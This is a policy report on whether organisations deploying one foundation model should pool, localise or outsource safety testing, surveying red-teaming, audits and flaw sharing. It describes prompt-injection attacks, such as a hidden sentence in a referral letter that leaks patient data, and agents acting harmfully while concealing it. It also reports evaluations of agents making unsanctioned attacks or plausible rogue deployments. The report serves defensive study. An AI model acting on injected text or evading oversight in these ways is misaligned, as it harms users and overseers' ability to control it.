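# Shared or Separate Safety Testing of an AI Model That Many Organisations Deploy

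## What is tested when many organisations use one model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many organisations build different products. Its developer (the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that trains the model and offers it to others. A deployer is an organisation that builds the model into a product or service and puts it to use. One model may have many deployers. *Under the radar?* (2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute study of how companies and researchers evaluate foundation models, raises the possibility of failures that cascade through hundreds of applications at once.

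Much of the safety testing of these models is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its flaws before others do. A flaw is a reproducible way a model or product behaves unsafely. Deployers of the same model could each red-team it, share their findings with each other, or all rely on a few independent testers. Choosing between these arrangements requires knowing exactly what is being tested, because the deployers' products are only partly the same.

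### One model, three products

Suppose a hospital group, a bank and a school-tutoring company all pay for the same model. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the three organisations reach it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and receive an answer. The hospital group builds an assistant that drafts discharge letters for doctors to check, the bank builds a chat assistant for its customers, and the tutoring company builds a homework helper for pupils aged eleven to sixteen.

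Each product has several layers. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The developer adds safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests and by filtering its inputs and outputs. The deployer then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. It may also connect a store of documents, from which the product retrieves passages for the model to use, and tools that let the model act, for instance by changing a record. Finally, users bring their own requests and history.

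| Layer | Hospital group | Bank | Tutoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's | The developer's | The developer's, altered by fine-tuning |
| Developer's safeguards | Standard | Standard | Standard filters; refusals may have shifted in fine-tuning |
| System prompt | Draft letters from the record only | Discuss accounts, give no investment advice | Give hints before answers |
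| Fine-tuning | None | None | Past lessons, marked by teachers |
| Retrieved documents | Patient records, referral letters | Account data, letters that customers upload | Textbooks, the pupil's earlier work |
| Tools | Save a draft to the record | Look up a balance, freeze a card | Calculator |
| Users | Doctors and ward clerks | Any customer, and anyone posing as one | Children |

The three products share only the top two rows, and the tutoring company shares those only in part. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) draws the boundary of "the model" in roughly the same place. It includes the components that the model's creator treats as self-contained and excludes those that the creator intends others to modify, such as system prompts and retrieval. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to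 Frontier AI*, use "system" for the whole stack and point out that one model can underpin many systems with different risk profiles.

Fine-tuning falls on both sides of that boundary. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as one in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, while the customer supplies specialised data and expertise. The resulting model belongs wholly to neither, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes of this sort can override built-in safety features. Organisations may also end up on different versions. If the bank stays on the spring release after the hospital group has moved to the autumn one, the two may no longer be running the same model.

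A base-model test examines the foundation model as the developer supplies it. A deployment test examines the finished product, with its instructions, documents, tools and users. When the hospital group and the bank each put a list of dangerous requests to the bare model, both are running base-model tests, and they duplicate work if neither sees the other's results. When the bank checks whether a caller can talk its assistant into freezing a stranger's card, it is running a deployment test, and the hospital group has nothing that test would apply to.

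Some behaviour comes from the way the layers combine. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier classifies the combined messages as a crisis, and the language model replies accordingly. A remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report on file about the employee, though each component may have worked as its maker intended. Typically nobody in such a chain can see all of it. Neumann and Singh criticise auditors for mostly examining either the model alone or the whole application from outside, which misses how the components in between interact.

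The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that developers run the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, and pass the necessary information down the supply chain. Deployers would handle the tasks for which they have better information or opportunity, which in practice means those related to the end use.

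### Four kinds of evidence about safety

The terms for testing are used loosely. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls both "evaluation" and "audit" contested terms, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying. The activities are easier to tell apart by what they produce than by name.

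A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. It produces a score that people can use to compare models, or two versions of one model.

Red-teaming produces examples of failures, each with the input that caused it, the model's response and ideally the conditions that reproduce it. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none. The results apply to one model at one moment, and most exercises test the model in isolation from the system around it. A red team that finds no failures has therefore shown little, unless the reader also knows how hard it tried and what methods it used.

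An audit judges whether a claim or a practice holds up, and it need not examine a model. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent early 2026 examining how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that those agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. This finding concerns the companies and their safeguards as much as any one model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) sets out a six-week review of the tests OpenAI itself uses to evaluate alignment. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an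 external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish.

In benchmarks, red-teaming and audits, someone deliberately looks for flaws. An incident report describes an event in use in which a flaw caused harm or nearly did, and what followed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has published both kinds of work. In September 2026 it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had, in simulated scenarios that the institute built for the purpose. It has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour that it had not set out to test, by an agent in one of its own routine cyber tests.

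### Who tests, and what they can reach

Deployers usually have the least access to the model, because they work through the ordinary paid interface, sending text and reading the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that testers confined to the commercial product get unreliable results because the developer's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few trials for sound statistics. But deployers can examine their own product. The bank can read its system prompt, conversation logs and tool permissions, which outside testers of the base model normally cannot. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings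 where harm occurs.

Charnock and colleagues grade the access that an outside tester may get beyond this:

- Black-box access before release lets the tester query the model and read its outputs. It can include the model's written reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training to refuse.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each next word, and the ability to fine-tune it.
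- White-box access opens the internals fully, so that the tester can view and change the model's internal states as it runs.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, changes this arrangement. If the three organisations had chosen one, each could inspect the weights itself, provided it had the staff.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research mostly work with black-box access and some additional access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving assessors early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. In return, the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators of Anthropic's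 Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week, although under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

Some of these terms have since loosened. For its 2026 risk report, METR received the four companies' most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought. The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, but they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw silently. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and admitted "embedded assessors" from four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't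 be enough* (2026) thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised, because assessors cannot read the internal messaging system and have only restricted contact with staff.

Government institutes can get deeper access, but developers grant it voluntarily and can decline. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. According to Hurel and colleagues, the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It shares its findings with the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. The US government had asked developers not to share new models with the British before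 release, but has since dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the institute's American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre now known as CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

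How much of a product such institutes should test is also unsettled. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that any legal requirement would have to specify whether it covers the base model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access.

Only the developer of a closed model routinely has everything below the deployer's layers: the weights, the training data, the unfiltered model and the record of past tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited. But a developer testing its model before release has no access to the hospital group's patient records or the bank's card-freezing tool, and may not know that either exists.

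### Four things to share

Pooling means that organisations give each other their test materials, results or reports of flaws. An agreement between the hospital group, the bank and the tutoring company to "share evaluations" could cover any of these, as well as incident reports, and each would give the recipient something different.

Test materials are the questions, scenarios and marking rules, which let the recipient run the test on its own product, including its layers. A set of conversations about self-harm might be useful to both the hospital group and the tutoring company, while questions on drug doses would be no use to the bank. Good materials are hard to invent. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, Anthropic argued that no single research team can explore all the useful scenarios, VentureBeat reported. Materials also become less useful as more people see them. Participants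 in the workshop behind Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* (2024) wanted part of every test set held back, because developers can train a model to pass a public test. A bank that reruns the hospital group's questions has not carried out an independent replication, which is a second test of the same model by people who did not design or run the first and do not depend on those who did.

Scores spare the recipient the work of testing, but they are harder to apply to another deployment. If the hospital group tells the bank that the model refused 94 per cent of harmful requests, the bank needs to know which version the group tested, whether the filters were on, and how many requests the test included. The tutoring company has fine-tuned its weights, so the figure describes a slightly different model from the one it uses. Shared results can also contain very little detail. In one case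 Charnock and colleagues mention, METR received only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

A flaw report is more specific. For example, the hospital group's red team might hide a sentence in a scanned referral letter that makes the assistant copy another patient's details into the discharge letter. The report would give the sentence, the model version, the set-up and the number of attempts that succeeded. The bank handles no referral letters, but its assistant reads letters that customers upload, so the bank can try the same trick. If it works, this is an example of transfer, where a flaw found in one model or deployment also appears in another. The same details would be just as useful to a thief. The potential for harm from spreading true information, such as a working attack, is called an information hazard. Charnock and colleagues'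 scale of what developers might disclose to evaluators reflects this problem by placing a bare list of known vulnerabilities at the minimal level, and full red-teaming transcripts and sets of adversarial prompts at the most comprehensive one.

Incident reports contain less information about the attack and more about the people affected. If the bank's assistant freezes the wrong customer's card, the bank can record who was affected, for how long and how it corrected the mistake. The report may well not identify the cause because, as Neumann and Singh observe, the effects of stacked components are difficult to trace to any one of them. The hospital group cannot rerun the incident. It can only check whether anything similar has happened on its own wards, and even for that, the bank would have to remove the customer's details before sharing the report.

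## Three answers: pool the tests, test every deployment, or pay several independent testers

Whether the hospital group, the bank and the tutoring company should share any of these things depends on what they think they have in common. People who focus on the shared model tend to conclude that its users should pool their findings, while those who focus on the finished product tend to conclude that each deployer has to test its own. Others worry more about who does the testing than about what gets tested, and want several outside testers who are independent of the developer and of one another.

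### Pool the tests

The case for pooling uses the economic idea of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, apply the term to the infrastructure of AI evaluation. They run a repository that collects test results from many sources in one format. They argue that everybody needs such infrastructure, "yet no single entity has sufficient incentive to build it alone". They estimate that rerunning only the tests already in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before counting human labelling, failed attempts or tests of agents.

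Applied to deployers of one model, the argument goes like this:

1. The products all run on the same model, so a flaw in the model can reach all of them.
2. A deployer that finds such a flaw can tell the others cheaply and still has everything it found.
3. A deployer that does not hear of the flaw must find it again, or wait for a customer or an attacker to find it.
4. Each deployer gets only part of the benefit of a sharing system, so none will build one alone.
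5. The deployers should therefore build one together and report to it any flaw they find in the model.

The repository holds mostly benchmark scores, so it is more relevant to incentives than to flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses "universal" flaws, which can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. The organisations that receive flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so whoever finds a universal flaw has to report it separately to every company affected. Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that involved several developers. Often the answer was to use several reporting systems, each with its own form and rules. Their remedy, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form that can send a report to several developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases.

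This version of the argument is about delay, so it would hold even if testing were free. If the hospital group's red team finds a trick in January and the bank doesn't learn of it until March, the bank's customers are exposed for two months to a known problem.

The large developers accept a narrower kind of pooling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement, signed in March 2025, under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum, an industry body, defends the narrow scope by arguing that broad sharing gives people too many reports they cannot use, and that companies stop sharing once they fear fines, lawsuits or lost business. It says the first year led to concrete improvements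 at member firms but gives no example. It plans to bring in more frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. Deployers such as the bank are not in the exchange, and would learn of a flaw only if a member decided to tell them.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the public-good argument. It argues that if no company has enough reason to build the infrastructure, the state should pay for it, as it pays for measurement standards. The paper proposes publicly funded institutes that would produce and maintain the tests, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they evaluate. This would pool the tests under outsiders' control, so the proposal also belongs with the case for independent testing.

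The incentive problem that justifies a pool also weakens it. Once the bank can read everybody else's findings, it has less reason to pay for its own red team, and if every deployer reasons this way, the pool will contain few findings. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their repository depends on broad adoption and that laboratories may leave out important details. Pooling is also useful only if the hospital group's findings are relevant to the bank, which many people who test finished products doubt.

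### Test every deployment

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots before launch. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, then made 33,600 harder ones by applying attack templates to them. They tested each chatbot as a whole, sending messages and reading replies as a user would. The chatbots responded notably differently, which the team attributes to differences in configuration and context. The paper's account of the pilot does not give the size of the difference or say whether both chatbots used the same model, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from the layers above the model.

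Their case for testing each product has these steps:

1. Users meet a product, and its system prompt, documents, fine-tuning and filters all affect how safely it behaves.
2. What counts as unsafe depends on who uses the product and what for.
3. A good result for the bare model, or for somebody else's product, therefore does not establish that this product is safe.
4. Each deployer has to test its own product, or pay someone to do so.

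The point about what counts as unsafe is more interesting, because it would hold even if the model behaved identically everywhere. Goh and colleagues suggest that a company making aerospace parts may not care much whether its assistant can be goaded into hateful language, but a wrong technical figure could be dangerous. For a chatbot that acts as a virtual companion, the priorities are reversed. They also imagine a refund chatbot that replies kindly and sensibly when a customer mentions self-harm. An ordinary safety classifier would pass that reply, but it would be a failure if the company didn't want the chatbot to respond to such messages at all.

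Other Singaporean bodies agree. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, points out that a model's tendency to make things up might produce a false historical date in general use and an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot. An agent might go further and process the wrong refund. A model's high rank on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a product built on it is fit to deploy. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from the government's media and technology regulator, concludes that no single safety baseline could apply to all applications and that each organisation has to set its own pass mark.

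AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* adds that connecting a model to an organisation's existing data and processes creates more possible points of failure. The foundation and IMDA ran a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms, and a permanent version opened in July 2025, according to the OECD. These Singaporean bodies work closely together, so their agreement should count as one well-developed view rather than several independent ones.

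Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give a more philosophical version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They start with phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone to a malicious web page or attachment. The email may be quite ordinary, such as a request to open an attachment before a deadline, and the model that wrote it has no access to the attachment. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. More generally, they argue that a safety question about a model is meaningful only if it specifies where and how people will use the model.

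This supports testing in context, but it falls well short of showing that every deployer should red-team. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they recommend defences where attackers strike, such as email scanners. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model reads). Those are much of what the hospital group and the bank have to worry about. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and think it important to train the model itself to refuse to produce it.

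The essay is also from early 2024. An agent that can read a user's files and remember earlier sessions has much more context than the chatbots of that time, so it is less true that the model lacks the information to determine what its work is for. But that context comes from the deployment, which is, if anything, a stronger reason to test the model within its deployment.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply by Cullen O'Keefe, objects that the claim is too broad. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions and said that red-teaming models was not useless, so the disagreement is mostly about how large the exceptions are.

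Reading what the developer has published may not spare a deployer much testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly all had a model card, which is the developer's description of the model, and 75.2 per cent had fields specific to safety. But the safety sections often contained only a warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

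This is good evidence that deployers of open-weight models cannot rely on the information they currently get. It is weaker evidence that they must do all the testing themselves, because Chae and colleagues propose to improve the shared information through clearer usage policies and licences and a standard safety card that records where a model came from and how its developer tested it.

The practical objection to testing every deployment is that many deployers cannot do it well. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, note that most people able to red-team at scale work for the AI laboratories. Companies that build applications may be unable or unwilling to match them, and may simply trust that the underlying model is safe. Kennedy and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap" and propose that public bodies run red-teaming exercises open to ordinary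 residents. In one American pilot in autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled to try to make three models misbehave in tasks such as planning meals and travel. Such exercises could help small companies, but each one covers a handful of products, and a popular model may have thousands of deployers.

If every deployer chooses its own tests and pass mark, patients and regulators have no way to compare two products. Singapore AISI lists this among the unsolved problems of the approach and calls for shared reporting standards.

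### Pay several independent testers

Neither of these answers says much about whether the tester can be trusted. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a long proposal led by Miles Brundage of the non-profit AVERI, starts there. Its case, extended to the demand for several testers, has five steps:

1. Many facts about a closed model's safety are confidential, and some should stay so, which means that the public cannot check them.
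2. Developers know these facts but have commercial reasons to present them favourably.
3. Outside experts with deep access and no stake in the outcome could check the facts and publish conclusions that others can use.
4. Any single tester has its own methods and gaps, and everyone who relies on it inherits them.
5. Several independent testers should therefore examine the model, and deployers should rely on what they find.

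The paper describes the alternative as companies "checking their own homework". Its objection applies even to honest developers, because close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and safety staff can be pressured to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. It also notes that government testing institutes in Britain and the United States have already found problems that developers fixed before release.

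Narayanan and Kapoor identify another problem with developers' own tests. Suppose a developer builds the best possible test of whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, and the test shows that it can. If the developer can't remove the ability, it must admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that people can use for attacks. It would have been better off commercially if it had never run the test. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead red-teaming, which puts them partly in this camp too. They are also wary of the third parties' interests, noting that for some time much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons came from groups with a few similar funders.

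The proposal is meant to spare deployers work that most of them do badly. The hospital group and the bank could rely on the same audit instead of each trying to evaluate the model. According to the paper, an audit would also help a deployer show afterwards that it had taken reasonable care, and would give insurers a basis for setting premiums. This is a form of sharing, so the disagreement with those who favour pooling is mostly about who produces the shared evaluation.

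*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion and what kinds of mistake or deception the audit could have missed.

| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
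| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Negligence; cherry-picked results; departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | One or more accredited organisations, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several accredited auditors, with a body that oversees them | Several million dollars a year |
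| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Lead auditors and several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The auditor gets more access at each level. At AAL-1 it works through an API, with some extra information, and largely relies on the company's own statements for the rest. At AAL-2 it interviews staff, reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company deployed. At AAL-3 it can look at any part of the company. AAL-4 borrows from arms-control treaty verification and includes unannounced inspections. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It describes its cost figures as very uncertain.

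Under these levels, the case for several testers looks weaker than the case for independent ones. An AAL-1 audit needs only one team, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach even that level. The proposal doesn't require multiple auditors until AAL-3, which the paper said might be feasible by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Using more than one at that level is partly a protection against a bad auditor, since the conclusion holds as long as at least one is honest and competent. So a bank that wants several independent teams to examine its model today is asking for more than the proposal calls for in current audits.

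Several auditors could also share a weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* blames the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard on auditors' reliance on a few large clients. Four testing firms would all have the same problem if they depended on the same few AI developers for access and income. At AAL-3, the paper requires auditors to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. It proposes that private firms do most of the work under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep experts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* favours public institutes. The bank might want to know that some of the many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more work if the proposal succeeded, though that is no reason to dismiss the argument.

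The paper also gives the deployment camp some of its best material. It warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor is right about the thing examined and wrong about the risk that matters. It describes four:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor examines the developer's best-behaved product and misses a riskier one, such as a version fine-tuned for a particular customer.
- Configuration drift: the weights stay the same, but someone relaxes a filter, adds a tool or changes the system prompt, and the finding no longer applies.
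- Safe components, unsafe assembly: a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to cause harm as part of an agent that takes many small steps.
- Boundary mismatch: the public product is secure, but thieves can steal the weights from a poorly protected server and use them without any safeguards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that auditors should examine the whole company that develops the model. Someone who favours testing every deployment would draw a different lesson from configuration drift and unsafe assembly, since both can happen just as easily inside the bank. The proposal excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, so an audit at any of the four levels would cover the bank's supplier but not the bank's own assistant.

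### Share the model tests, keep the product tests local

The obvious compromise is to test in layers. Somebody tests the base model once, or a few times, and shares the results with every deployer. Each deployer then tests only what it has added. The hospital group, the bank and the tutoring company would all read the same report on whether the model gives in to known attacks or helps with dangerous requests. The bank would test its card-freezing tool, and the hospital group would test the discharge letters. The tutoring company would also have to rerun some of the base-model tests, because its fine-tuning may have changed the model's answers.

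People in different camps support this. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for adding deployment-level assessments to its audits, and argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. Goh and colleagues want tests of applications to "complement, not replace" the developer's own. The camps also share members. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that safety lies outside the model, both contributed to FLARE-AI, and O'Keefe contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

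In IMDA's starter kit, how far tests can be shared depends on the kind of risk. The kit recommends common benchmarks for undesirable content, with separate ones for Western, Singaporean and South-East Asian contexts. It recommends none for bias in decision-making, because what counts as a fair outcome differs from one use to another. It also recommends none for data leakage, because what an application can leak depends on what it can access. For prompt attacks, it lists public benchmarks but warns that deployers may need to adapt them.

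People who favour pooling object to the word "local". The hospital group found the hidden sentence in the referral letter through a deployment test, so a strict layered scheme would leave the finding at the hospital, where the bank could not use it. Whoever finds a flaw often cannot tell at first which layer caused it. Longpre and colleagues accept reports of every kind for FLARE-AI and sort them afterwards. The developers they consulted also wanted to know the model version and whether the user had reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, so a useful report about the model includes facts about the deployment.

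Those who favour testing every deployment worry that a reassuring report on the base model will tempt a deployer with a small budget, such as a hospital group, to test its own product lightly. Kennedy and colleagues describe this kind of misplaced trust. Goh and colleagues fear the reverse, that developers will feel free to test less once deployers run their own tests. Both could happen at once, with each party assuming that the other has done the difficult testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the systems change.

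Advocates of independent testing can point out that the layered scheme leaves open who tests the base model. If the developer does, every deployer gets the developer's own account of its work. If one outside firm does, all the deployers share that firm's blind spots and no longer run the duplicate tests that might have exposed them. Duplicate tests are wasteful, but they give testers several chances to catch a flaw. Supporters of the layered scheme can reply that more than one team should test the shared layer, but this uses up some of the savings that made sharing attractive.

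The layered view is popular partly because it leaves these matters open. Supporters of pooling can read it as a call to share more, while supporters of deployment testing can read it as permission to discount what others share. It is probably broadly right, since few people in any camp seriously defend testing at only one level, but it gives the bank little guidance on how to divide its budget.

### Where the camps part

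Most of the remaining disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could help to settle:

- How often does a flaw in one product appear in another built on the same model? Pooling flaw reports is worth most if this is common. If it is rare, or happens only with minor flaws, the deployment camp is mostly right. The answer may well differ between, say, attacks that defeat the model's refusals and mistakes that come from a badly written system prompt.
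- How much does a second team find that the first one missed? If testers with similar training and tools keep finding the same things, paying for several of them buys little.
- What does duplicated testing cost, and who would pay for a shared alternative? A pool that saves everyone money in total can still fail if no single member wants to fund it.
- How long does a result stay true, and how far can a deployer change the product before the result stops applying? A base-model report that expires within weeks is a poor substitute for local tests, however good it was on the day.
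- Will organisations report their own failures to a pool when they could keep quiet?

The law bears on the last of these, and on the rest of the choice in several ways:

- Can competitors exchange test results without breaking competition law? The Frontier Model Forum had to design its agreement around this.
- Does telling a pool about a flaw trigger a duty to tell a regulator? The forum warns that if it does, companies will share less.
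- If the bank learns of a flaw from the hospital group and does not fix it, is the bank more exposed in court than if it had never heard?
- How far does relying on somebody else's audit count as reasonable care, as *Frontier AI Auditing* hopes it will? A court or regulator that wanted evidence about the deployer's own product would still expect the deployer to have tested it.

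## Whether a flaw belongs to the model or to the deployment

Suppose the hospital group reports that a hidden sentence in a referral letter makes its assistant leak another patient's details. If the same trick works on the bank's assistant, one report protects both organisations. If it doesn't, the bank has spent an afternoon checking for a flaw it doesn't have. Sharing a passed test can do more harm, because the bank may rely on the hospital group's result when its own product would have failed.

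The ideal experiment would collect flaws from many products built on one model and test for each flaw in all the other products. Researchers have mostly run narrower experiments, in which they either try an attack on other models or tasks, or keep the model the same and change one layer above it, such as the system prompt.

### Attacks that work in many products

Much of the evidence for transfer comes from two public competitions on the platform of Gray Swan AI, a security company, sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute and several large developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent one, in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a job, such as sorting emails or fixing code, and let the attacker control one item the model would read. In most scenarios,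 an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To test whether attacks that beat one model also beat others, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus, though they worked 25 to 64 per cent of the time on other weak models. A flaw in a well-defended model is therefore worth reporting even to organisations that use a different model.

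The hospital group and the bank use the same model for different jobs, so they need to know whether an attack that works in one scenario also works in others. Some attacks do, including a group of 63 nearly identical ones from a single participant that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. This count covers only successes, so it doesn't give the chance that such an attack will work in a new scenario. The next-widest group succeeded in eight scenarios. The scenario also mattered a great deal for some models. In the main rounds, at least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

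Even an exact repeat of an attack could fail. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many did not work a second time. The Claude and GPT models were among the more consistent, with at least half of the reruns succeeding. If the bank tries the hospital group's attack once and it fails, the bank has therefore learned very little.

For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so three weeks of attacks gave no sign that successful attacks were becoming harder to find. However, the number of successes is a poor guide to how many distinct flaws remain undiscovered. Participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for others, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the transfer results. A few skilled people also had a large influence. The success rates are probably higher than a real thief would achieve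 with a single message, because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the earlier, larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks that worked on strong models again often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

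It also provides some of the most direct evidence about deployers that share a model. One attack, with minimal changes, worked for 58 per cent of the harmful behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single report of it could have warned the deployers of about half of the products on those models. But the paper presents this attack as unusually general, and says most attacks were closely tailored to one model and one behaviour. Those models are also well behind current ones.

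Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a shared weakness. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks developed on a base model worked significantly better on models fine-tuned from it than attacks developed on unrelated models. The tutoring company should therefore take an interest in flaws that the other two find, even though its weights now differ from theirs.

### What the system prompt changes

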